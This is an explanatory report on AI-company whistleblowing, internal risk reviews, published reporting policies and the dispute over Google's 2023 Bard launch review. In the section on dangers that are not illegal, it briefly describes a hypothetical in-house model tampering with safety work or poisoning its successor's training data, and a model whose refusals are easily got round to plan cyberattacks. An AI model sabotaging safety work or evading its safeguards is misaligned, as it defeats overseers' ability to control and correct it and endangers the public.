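# How AI safety concerns inside technology companies reach the public: employees, journalists and legal protection

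## What employees know, and the routes by which it gets out

Employees are one of the public's main sources of knowledge about how AI companies judge the dangers of their own products. Before a company releases a chatbot or a new model, its staff usually carry out some kind of internal risk review of the harms it could cause. The reviewers often belong to a responsible AI team, also called an ethics or responsible innovation team, which works to find and reduce such harms. Launch announcements seldom include what the reviewers found or what executives did about it. Outsiders learn this later, if at all, when someone involved talks to a reporter, resigns and explains why, or complains to an authority.

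### What only insiders can see

Outsiders can test a chatbot once it's on sale, but they can't test unreleased models, read test results the company chose not to publish, or know that an executive launched a product against a reviewer's advice. In 2023, hardly any laws required companies to disclose such things.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten leading developers on 100 specific points of voluntary disclosure about their flagship models. The average score was 37. Companies were fairly open about their models' capabilities, earning 62 percent of the available points, but they earned only 24 percent for risks and 26 percent for measures to reduce them. Most did not explain how or why they had made certain release decisions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its flagship model at the time, left out even the model's size.

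*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell back to about 40 in 2025. These scores are roughly comparable at best. Much of the 2024 rise came from a new method, under which companies sent the researchers previously unpublished information, and the 2025 edition used different indicators and a different set of companies. Still, the scores give no sign that the industry is growing steadily more open.

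Outsiders know least about the models that companies run only in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list user reports, academic research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as the ordinary ways people learn about a released system. A model used only in-house generates none of these. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Even a specialist primer on in-house models, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), calls its own description of them speculative for lack of outside insight. California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should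 Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that the Californian law doesn't specify what the public should be told.

Most of what the world knows about AI developers' practices is information the developers chose to release, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by the state's governor. Disclosure by employees is the exception. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped build a model know enough to recognise its risks. Employees' knowledge also has limits, since someone who tested a model may not know what the engineers fixed a month later.

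### One concern, several names

People who study whistleblowing disagree about what it covers. The European Commission's *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)*, a page explaining the EU's whistleblowing law, counts reports of breaches of Union law. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide to handling concerns inside organisations, includes reports of practices that are merely immoral. The wider sense is more useful for AI: a whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it to a person or body able to act on it.

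Suppose that two weeks before the launch of a chatbot, Dana, a reviewer at a software company, finds that it gives confident, wrong advice about doses of common medicines, and she concludes that it isn't ready. If she writes this to the head of product, who can postpone the launch, she is blowing the whistle, even though nobody in the office would call it that. If she instead gives the test results to a journalist without permission, she has made a leak, because she has passed internal information to an outsider. She has also made a public disclosure, which is a report to the press or the public rather than to the employer or an authority. If she takes the results to a government agency under a law that covers reports of this kind, she has made a protected disclosure, and the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. If she resigns after the launch and publishes an essay that relies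 only on what any user of the chatbot can see, she has made a public disclosure without leaking anything.

The terms overlap, and none of them depends on how serious the danger is. A colleague of Dana's who sends the launch date to a gossip site has leaked but hasn't blown the whistle. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on the law in force, the subject of the report and who receives it, so an employee can be protected for sending a spreadsheet to a regulator but dismissed for sending the same one to a reporter. Protection may not prevent retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer inflicts because of a report, but it gives the employee a legal claim afterwards.

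### The five routes

According to Ethical Systems, the great majority of employees first raise concerns inside the organisation, and they turn to the press or a government agency when employers punish or discourage internal reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Half of the first reports in those cases went outside the organisation, as did at least 83 percent of the last reports. But the cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, which would rarely include someone whose manager listened and fixed the problem. This may be why internal reporting appears less common in the study.

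**A manager or review body.** Unlike outsiders, Dana's manager and whichever group signs off the risk review can hold the launch, order more tests or narrow the product before anyone is hurt. They can also overrule her, or acknowledge her concern and do nothing. Some companies add a formal channel. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers employees a way to report concerns, anonymously if they choose, and promises protection from retaliation, but a written policy doesn't show how managers behave. Dana risks losing her job, or quieter penalties such as a poor rating or a move to another project. Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company removed her and later her colleague Margaret Mitchell. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, she recalled how little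 standing such critics had: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

A company's board can question the chief executive, commission an investigation and, as a last resort, replace the people who made the decision. An ordinary reviewer may have no regular way to reach the directors. For Dana, writing to them means bypassing everyone who decides her pay. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They doubted that corporate governance alone could overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight. Directors may lack information as well as the will to act. Charnock and colleagues include board members among the people whom fuller disclosure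 about internal models would reassure.

Employees can report to **a government authority**. An agency with jurisdiction can demand documents, question executives and seek penalties, but finding one is difficult. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), the US government had no clear hub for receiving reports about what AI models could do. Bullock and Arnold point to a Californian statute that covers reports of lawbreaking, so the paper overstated the problem when it said that employees of AI companies had no whistleblower protections at all. A report can also get lost among many others. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets and runs a much-praised whistleblower programme, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker, though an award depends on a penalty and can come years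 after the tip. Legal protection tends to be strongest for reports to government. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement, which forbids sharing company information, may still hesitate, because the threat of a lawsuit can deter her even if the company would lose.

**A journalist.** Reporters can't compel anyone to act, but they can check Dana's account against documents and other witnesses, put it to the company and publish it. Legislators, customers or investors may then act. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told the press about its harvesting of roughly 50 million Facebook profiles, and a series of federal inquiries followed. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019), a law review article, describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure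 agreement. Dana would run the same risk, along with dismissal, and the law would give her little protection. Even the AI whistleblower bill that US senators introduced in 2025 doesn't cover reports to the media. Her main protection would be the reporter keeping her name secret. In Beri and Baker's sample, all four people who sought anonymity had it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

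Dana can take her concern to the whole public by making an open statement under her own name. Readers can then weigh her experience and motives, which they can't do with an unnamed source, and a legislature can call her to testify, but nobody who hears her has to act. She gives up her anonymity and may lose money. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to accept a non-disparagement clause or lose their vested equity, the share-like units they had already earned. The clause forbade criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Beri and Baker mention that speaking openly may also deter retaliation, because everyone would see it.

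Of the thirty whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, 57 to 67 percent faced retaliation, 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and 43 to 57 percent suffered career damage for speaking up. The ranges reflect cases where the record is unclear. The sample is small, consists of people whose reports succeeded and became famous, and includes no cases later than 2020. It is reasonable evidence that going public tends to harm whistleblowers, but we can infer little from it about what happens to a reviewer who sends her boss an uncomfortable memo.

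### Dangerous without being illegal

Dana's worry is among the more everyday concerns. Chatbots make things up, and some turn abusive. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after launch, after users had provoked it into praising Hitler. A more serious concern is that a model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. More serious still is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. Charnock and colleagues describe how a model that a company uses for its own research could tamper with safety work or poison its successor's training data if it had acquired aims its developers never intended. The signers of the 2024 letter listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction.

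Much of what employees know about breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that beats its rivals. A routine internal test then shows that, with a little effort to get round its refusals, the model can plan and execute cyberattacks that the testers expect would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to evade, and it misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find some broad criminal statute that fits. Before one, it is highly uncertain whether any of this is unlawful, and an employee who had quietly given the results to a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired her. A lawyer would probably focus on the false public statement. Without it, the legal case would be weaker, but the model would be just as dangerous.

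The California report by Bommasani and colleagues notes that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. Whistleblower laws have mostly developed to deal with lawbreaking. An employee who reports that the company skipped its own tests may therefore have no offence to name, unlike one who reports a forged invoice.

Legislators can extend protection to reports of danger itself, but they then have to decide how much danger and how much proof to require. One standard, already used for US federal employees, covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Dana could perhaps meet it, since she has transcripts containing wrong doses. A colleague who suspects that the next model will learn to deceive its overseers would struggle to do so. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for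 a government-led effort to build human-level AI, objects that experts disagree so widely about AI risk that a specific danger may be hard to prove. It cites a proposal to ask instead for reasonable belief, which protects anyone who had good grounds for a report, even if the report turns out to be mistaken.

Bullock and Arnold worry that if a whistleblower law is too broad, disgruntled employees could take valuable technical secrets to a competitor and call it a warning. They therefore accept that fears of highly speculative harm will probably go unprotected. This is a significant concession, because the earliest warnings are the most useful and come when the evidence is thinnest.

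### The market in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and gained more than a million users in five days. Meta had released a similar chatbot three months earlier to little interest; Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said it was boring "because it was made safe". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in January 2023 that Google had responded to ChatGPT with a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing harms. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and began building the chatbot into its office software. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI work. Companies across the industry were also cutting thousands of jobs, including 12,000 at Google, and Elon Musk had already disbanded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led that team, expected other companies to sideline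 their internal critics as they tried to catch up with OpenAI.

The Inquirer's account of the pressure at Google and Meta relied on six current and former employees, some of whom stayed anonymous because they did not have permission to speak. Both companies said they were still testing and reviewing their systems carefully. Some of the frustration at Google came from people who thought the safety process was too cautious and had kept good technology off the market for fear of bad publicity.

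## How a concern is raised inside a company, and where it stops

Most internal warnings about an AI product begin as routine work. A product team asks for a review, a reviewer writes down what could go wrong, and someone more senior decides what to do. Companies arrange these steps differently and seldom describe them in public, so much of the evidence comes from researchers' interviews with staff. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done responsible AI work at technology companies.

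### From request to launch

Often a review happens only if the product team asks for one, and some teams don't ask. Academics had repeatedly criticised one large technology company's algorithms for racial bias, but a director there told researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because ethical problems rarely came up and each team had its own standards.

Teams that do ask for a review often ask late, when they have trained the model and are about to release it. Earlier on, a reviewer can suggest a different design or leaving AI out of the feature, which several interviewees thought was sometimes the right answer. Dana found the wrong drug doses two weeks before launch, so almost anything she proposes now threatens the launch date, and executives often set those dates with investors in mind.

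Next the reviewer writes her assessment, which normally describes the harms she found, how serious they are and what the team should change. Dana writes that the chatbot isn't ready. Her manager or a company lawyer may edit the draft before it reaches whoever approves the launch. Some edits are legitimate, since reviewers make mistakes and can overstate their findings. But if an editor replaces "not ready" with "monitor after launch", the executive who signs may never learn that anyone wanted to wait. Google's 2023 review of its chatbot Bard led to a dispute over an edit of this kind.

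Reviewers soften their own warnings too. A doctoral student who had held AI ethics roles at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and instead told them she was there to help make a better product. This tactic is sensible and may be the only way to get a meeting, but it presents a danger as a quality problem, which a busy team can leave for the next version.

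According to these interviews, the product manager, who controlled the schedule and the budget, then generally decided what to do. The ethics staff could recommend changes but could not require them. They could appeal to a senior executive, though a former engineer who had done ethics work at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to get in the way of a colleague's launch. Another interviewee said that calling loudly for a delay was risky because the process did not allow for it.

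If Dana had a veto, the launch would wait until she agreed or until someone above her overruled her and took responsibility. It's hard to tell whether anyone at the leading AI companies has that power. Many of them have published safety frameworks that set out how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these documents and found it unclear who makes the final decision or can block it. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Vague wording leaves room for judgement on questions nobody has faced before, but it also means that an employee who thinks the company should have paused can't cite a sentence that required it to.

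Giving the veto to someone in Dana's position could easily make her too cautious, because a reviewer may get the blame for a harmful launch but no credit when a useful product reaches people sooner. Some reviewers also don't want the power. One man left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected to have to tell teams to pull a product just before launch. He told Ali and colleagues that he had no protection, and that people in such roles are often too junior to make these decisions.

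### What the workplace studies found

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may miss people with the most sensitive stories. One of the four authors worked at Google.

Engineers mostly told the interviewees they were happy to help, but the companies' incentives made this difficult. Promotions depended on launches and on measures such as revenue or monthly users, and results in ethics were hard to count. An intern at a company that earned its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone find it. When reviewers offered engineers a tool for testing fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, and often there was no answer.

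Frequent reorganisations made concerns harder to raise. One intern had three bosses in three months. A reviewer could spend a long time winning a manager's trust and then lose that contact overnight, and without formal authority she had little else to rely on. Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to find allies and persuade people one at a time. Whether a team fixed a problem therefore depended heavily on who was on it. A concern dropped this way may leave no written rejection for a reporter to find later.

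For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked in software, at companies of every size, about ethical concerns with systems they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. People with concerns chose to take part, so the study shows what can happen but not how often.

The outcome depended a good deal on how much of the business a concern called into question. An engineer's report of a possible error in a crane safety simulation led to a prompt investigation, which found a data entry mistake. When the same engineer worried that rounding off GPS coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance, he proposed a third answer, "maybe", for homes near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, thought it was pointless to complain about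 the business itself because the founders would simply let him leave.

Some employees succeeded by giving a reason other than their real one. A machine-learning researcher who feared surveillance steered his project away from identifying strangers' faces and towards checking whether two pictures showed the same person. He argued that the team was too short-staffed for the harder task, so anyone who read the project's files would see a decision about resources.

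An engineer on hospital software told his manager that he would not release a rushed update, even if he was fired for it, and management reconsidered. Other interviewees couldn't risk losing their jobs, citing dependants, medical conditions and work visas that can force a person to leave the country unless they find a new job quickly. Resigning often changed little because the company hired a replacement, although one contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. Several people described anxiety or depression, and one was sick in the car park before work.

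IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a newer survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. According to IT Brew, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, and most would ignore the problem if their job put them in a compromising position. This suggests that developers have misgivings far more often than they confront anyone about them. However, the answers date from 2024 and come from developers in general, and regretting a project is much less specific than knowing about a danger.

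### Meta's automated reviews

In all these accounts a person examines the product. Meta planned to change that for most of its reviews, according to internal documents leaked to the US broadcaster NPR. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), NPR reported that Meta would automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve changes to the company's platforms before release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Humans would no longer review projects by default, but would still review those that involved new risks or that a team wanted them to examine.

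Meta replied that it wanted to streamline decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and would still have human experts handle novel and complex issues. But the documents showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta has a reasonable case for automating the review of routine changes, since software can apply the same checks every time and leave reviewers free for harder problems. But the outcome depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire, and a team that hasn't noticed the wrong drug doses can't mention them. Automation also removes a potential witness, because a reviewer who had read the file could object to the launch or tell someone afterwards that the company knew.

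### Going around the manager

An employee whose manager overrules her may be able to raise the concern elsewhere in the company. A hotline takes reports by telephone or online, often anonymously, and passes them to compliance staff or lawyers. Hotlines are better suited to reports of a forged invoice than to reports of a dangerous model, because an investigator needs technical detail to judge the model, and in a small team that detail can reveal who sent the report. An ombudsman listens in confidence and can advise or mediate, but usually can't order the company to act. A concern may also reach a committee of the board.

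*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that internal channels be anonymous and independent of both executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control. Employees who report a concern should get monthly updates and, ideally, be able to write to the board directly. Directors should see reports and responses every quarter. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and campaigns for their protection, so these are an advocate's standards, though the guide draws on established ones from outside the AI industry.

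In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) proposes that these developers adopt an arrangement most listed companies already use. A team of internal auditors checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board. Product teams remain responsible for the risks of what they build, risk and compliance staff help and challenge them, and the auditors are independent of both. In Dana's case, the auditors could check, without retesting the chatbot, whether the company had carried out the review it promised, who had changed her draft, and whether the person who approved the launch had seen the doses. Schuett suggests that they could also receive concerns from employees, which would then reach directors without passing through the executives who wanted to launch.

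He concedes that audits add friction and that senior managers can capture the auditors. The benefits also depend on individuals being able to recognise a bad practice, which is a serious difficulty in a field with so few settled practices. Auditors also cannot replace employees who speak up. In figures that Ganz and Koch cite from other industries, whistleblowers uncovered 40 percent of fraud and internal audits uncovered 16.5 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero on internal audit. Those companies may still employ auditors, but their frameworks document no role for auditors in managing these risks.

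Outside reviewers could do some of the same work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses having an independent firm check whether a company follows its own framework, and reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to such reviews. Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, although they may also censor themselves. Companies' fear of leaks has some basis, since one study found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. A more basic limit of these reviews is that a company can pass by complying with a weak framework.

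### What the companies publish

California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but outsiders can judge a channel only if the company publishes its rules. In July 2025, AIWI began campaigning for companies to publish them. AIWI (2025) announced that OpenAI was then the only leading developer to have published its policy, and that it had done so after the scandal over its non-disparagement clauses. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one company, which it does not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

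OpenAI still publishes the most about how its employees can raise concerns. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), they could go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous "Integrity Line". In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that these channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The January version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), puts the compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line. AIWI welcomed this as partly resolving the conflict of interest.

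The new version sets out different procedures for misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assign an investigator and give an update within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, compliance staff consult experts and may pass it to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and sets no similar deadline for it.

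Suppose Dana worked there. She could report misconduct and expect an investigation if a manager had deliberately skipped a test that company policy required. If everyone had followed the rules and the chatbot still gave wrong doses, she would have a safety concern instead, and the compliance team would ask whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. If so, it could close the matter, even if the decision was bad. OpenAI defends this approach by saying that people disagree in good faith about AI safety and that resolving such questions takes a lot of context. That's fair, and few researchers would speak freely if every technical argument led to an investigation of their colleagues. But this approach leaves Dana with a right to be heard by the same leaders who may already have decided to launch.

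OpenAI protects anyone with a reasonable belief that a safety concern needs more attention, and tells staff they may go to outside authorities without informing the company first. It also lists leaks to the media among the misconduct that employees should report.

Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because of its scope. Since safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, an employee worried about a model giving wrong medical advice would probably need another way to report it.

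The other companies publish less about their policies. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Google's code of conduct does list ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and Google gave the institute further details about investigations and confidentiality. xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, according to the company answers in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta also acknowledges having a policy, but AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison made before Anthropic published its policy, lists Meta's as unpublished. Microsoft, which AIWI doesn't rate, makes its public promise to employees who report concerns in its safety framework.

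In the institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, Anthropic received a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose to fourth place and xAI fell to seventh with a failing grade. An earlier edition of the index used 33 indicators in six areas, so a company's overall grade is weak evidence of how it treats an employee who complains.

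### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Companies could show how well their channels work by publishing how many reports they receive, what they do about them and how many of the people who made them later left the company. AIWI found no AI company that did this in its comparison. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. A low number of reports wouldn't necessarily be a good sign. AIWI cites research on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, in which companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

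The limited evidence from AI companies comes mainly from AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders. A large share did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that reporting would be useless or even a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no percentages, and people who talk to a whistleblower organisation may trust their employers less than most employees do. The comments still show what a reporting policy would have to overcome.

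One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI's policy covers some of these, such as isolating an employee or singling her out for negative treatment because she raised a concern. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. If Dana got a poor rating three months after her complaint, she could describe it as negative treatment for raising a concern, and her manager could describe it as performance management.

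## Google's review of Bard, 2023

In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products recommended that the company hold back Bard, its new chatbot. Google released Bard that month. In April, The New York Times and then Bloomberg reported that the reviewers' boss, Jen Gennai, had intervened after they submitted their risk review. The two reports differ about what she did, and she gave each publication an explanation.

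### What the reviewers were there to do

Google adopted a set of AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to provide computer vision for Pentagon drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer also mentions a consumer backlash against Duplex, an AI system that would phone restaurants without saying it was a machine. Gennai founded and led the Responsible Innovation group, which checked projects against the principles. According to WinBuzzer, her group made the first assessment and a council of senior executives sat above it. Google had completed 100 reviews by then and said most of the projects fitted the principles.

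Google's undated outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes three steps. First, any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas. Second, reviewers weigh the likely benefits and harms, consult experts on subjects such as privacy and security, and apply precedents. Finally, they decide whether Google should pursue the project. According to the outline, every review is different, but on paper the process gives reviewers far more power than most of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had.

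But Bloomberg found that most of Google's ethics reviews were voluntary, so many products could avoid one. Gennai's team had to review products in a few sensitive areas, such as biometrics and children's products, and other teams could choose whether to ask. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, said that YouTube and Safe Search, which heard from customers when something went wrong, did seek out reviews, but he considered them exceptions. He still thought Google was heading in the right direction. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, two former employees, told Tech Brew they had seen little progress on the company's other goals for its ethics work.

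Because Google's review system was voluntary, Bard's reviewers worked in a company where many teams saw a review as optional advice. Bard did get a review, though, so the voluntary system doesn't explain its release.

In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation group into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presents the move as a way to centralise governance across the company.

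### From the "code red" to the launch

Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but was slow to release it. From August 2022, the public could try a limited version, based on the company's LaMDA language model, in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Employees had for years proposed chat features for search in internal memos. A former Google researcher told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company did not want the responsibility of giving people a single answer, which might be wrong. Timnit Gebru thought Google hadn't had a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Under either explanation, ChatGPT's release gave Google a reason to hurry but did not make Google's technology safer.

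Senior leaders issued the "code red" in December 2022 to speed up AI work, as Rowe recounts in *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* (2023). The Times reviewed a recording in which Gennai told her staff about a meeting of the senior review council. She said that Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, had told the executives there that releasing AI was now the company's priority, and that some of them had replied that they would maintain safety standards.

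That same month, Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary to launch products faster, according to Bloomberg. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* repeats the remark. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. A product still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for fairness, the company's term for reducing bias.

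It's unclear how Google calculated these scores, so a fairness score of 85 percent doesn't necessarily mean that 15 percent of a chatbot's answers were biased. There was also a reasonable argument for the lower figure, since no language model is free of bias and a company that insisted on near-perfection in every category would never release one. But Gennai proposed it weeks after a competitor's launch, to a group that was supposed to decide such questions on their merits.

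In January 2023 the Times described an internal presentation about how Google would respond to ChatGPT. Through a "Green Lane", Google would push the employees who checked AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Google's competitor OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and it's hard to read the word another way.

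A faster review can be as good as a slow one, especially if most of the slow review was spent waiting in a queue. Self-review is harder to defend because the people who most want a product to launch would also judge whether it was safe.

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a part-time researcher at Google, resigned in 2023, partly over what he called research censorship. According to the Times, he had written a paper warning that the largest models were more vulnerable to attack and could expose private data. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes in 2022, more than a year after the company's dispute with Gebru and Margaret Mitchell over another critical paper. He refused and published the paper through the École Polytechnique, the French university where he taught. Google reviews publications separately from products, so his case is little direct evidence about Bard. But it suggests that employees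 who found problems with large models had trouble telling people outside the company, even in an academic paper.

Google asked employees to test Bard before the public launch. One tester called it a "pathological liar". Others said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, drawing on Bloomberg, says that almost 7,000 people saw the message and that many agreed.

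The message shows that Bard's faults were widely known at Google, but engineers may have fixed some of them before the release. The formal risk review is stronger evidence because specialists completed it in March, just before the launch, to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March and called it an experiment. In its launch announcement, Google (2023) said Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA and conceded that large language models were "not without their faults".

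### Two accounts of the same review

The two reports agree that members of Gennai's team thought Bard wasn't ready. They describe her response differently.

| | The New York Times | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the whole article | 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, documents and a recording | 18 current and former Google workers and internal documents |
| What the reviewers concluded | Google should block the release | Bard was not ready because it could cause harm |
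| What Gennai did | Took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | Overruled the evaluation |
| Gennai's reply | Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks | It was not her decision alone. She added risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with further training, guardrails and disclaimers |

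If Gennai openly overruled her staff, the senior leaders could have read the objection alongside her reasons for rejecting it, and would have launched Bard knowing that two specialists wanted to stop it. If she removed the recommendation, they may have seen a list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it thought the product should wait.

Gennai's replies are compatible with much of what the reporters say she did. In one edit, she could have added several risks to the list, rated the existing ones as less severe and deleted the recommendation. Her point about experiments is a reason for removing the recommendation, and she does not deny in either reply that the reviewers made one. The factual dispute is over severity. Gennai says she corrected mistakes, while the Times' sources say she played down the danger, and a manager could make the same change to a document to correct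 a real error or to minimise a risk.

Some people in the field would support her view that reviewers of an experiment shouldn't judge whether to launch it. They believe that releasing a product in a "beta" phase, after reducing the predictable risks, is the only way to discover how it causes harm in the real world. On that view, a reviewer should list the dangers and suggest safeguards, and executives should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) makes a similar case for public testing, and adds that it may be unfair to criticise Google alone when OpenAI's and Microsoft's chatbots also made things up.

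However, calling Bard an experiment would not have protected someone who followed its diving advice, and the risk was predictable because the testers had already found that advice. According to Google's outline of its review process, reviewers decide whether to pursue a project. The outline may have been out of date by 2023, or Google may have had a different rule for experiments. If there was such a rule, two professional reviewers apparently either didn't know about it or didn't accept it.

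The evidence is weaker than the number of people interviewed suggests. Fifteen and eighteen are the totals for long articles covering many subjects, and the Times attributes its description of the edit to two people familiar with the process. Bloomberg also relies on unnamed people for this part of its story. Some may have spoken to both outlets, and if so, the second report doesn't independently confirm the first. Gennai is the only participant who gave her account under her own name, and she had her reputation to defend.

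Most of the later coverage repeats Bloomberg's reporting and adds no new witnesses. It can also make the events less clear. Bloomberg describes the comments of employees who tested Bard separately from the formal review, but SiliconANGLE writes as if the testers had taken their complaints to the safety team and Google had then overruled an evaluation based on them.

Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had carried out enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But ethics staff said they had been told "not to get in the way" of generative AI products, according to the summary in 9to5Google's *Googlers say Bard AI is 'useless'*. Digital Trends' *Google's ChatGPT rival is an ethical mess, say Google's own workers* contrasts Google's 2021 promise to double its AI ethics team with workers' description of the group as "disempowered and demoralized". Brian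 Gabriel, a Google spokesman, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

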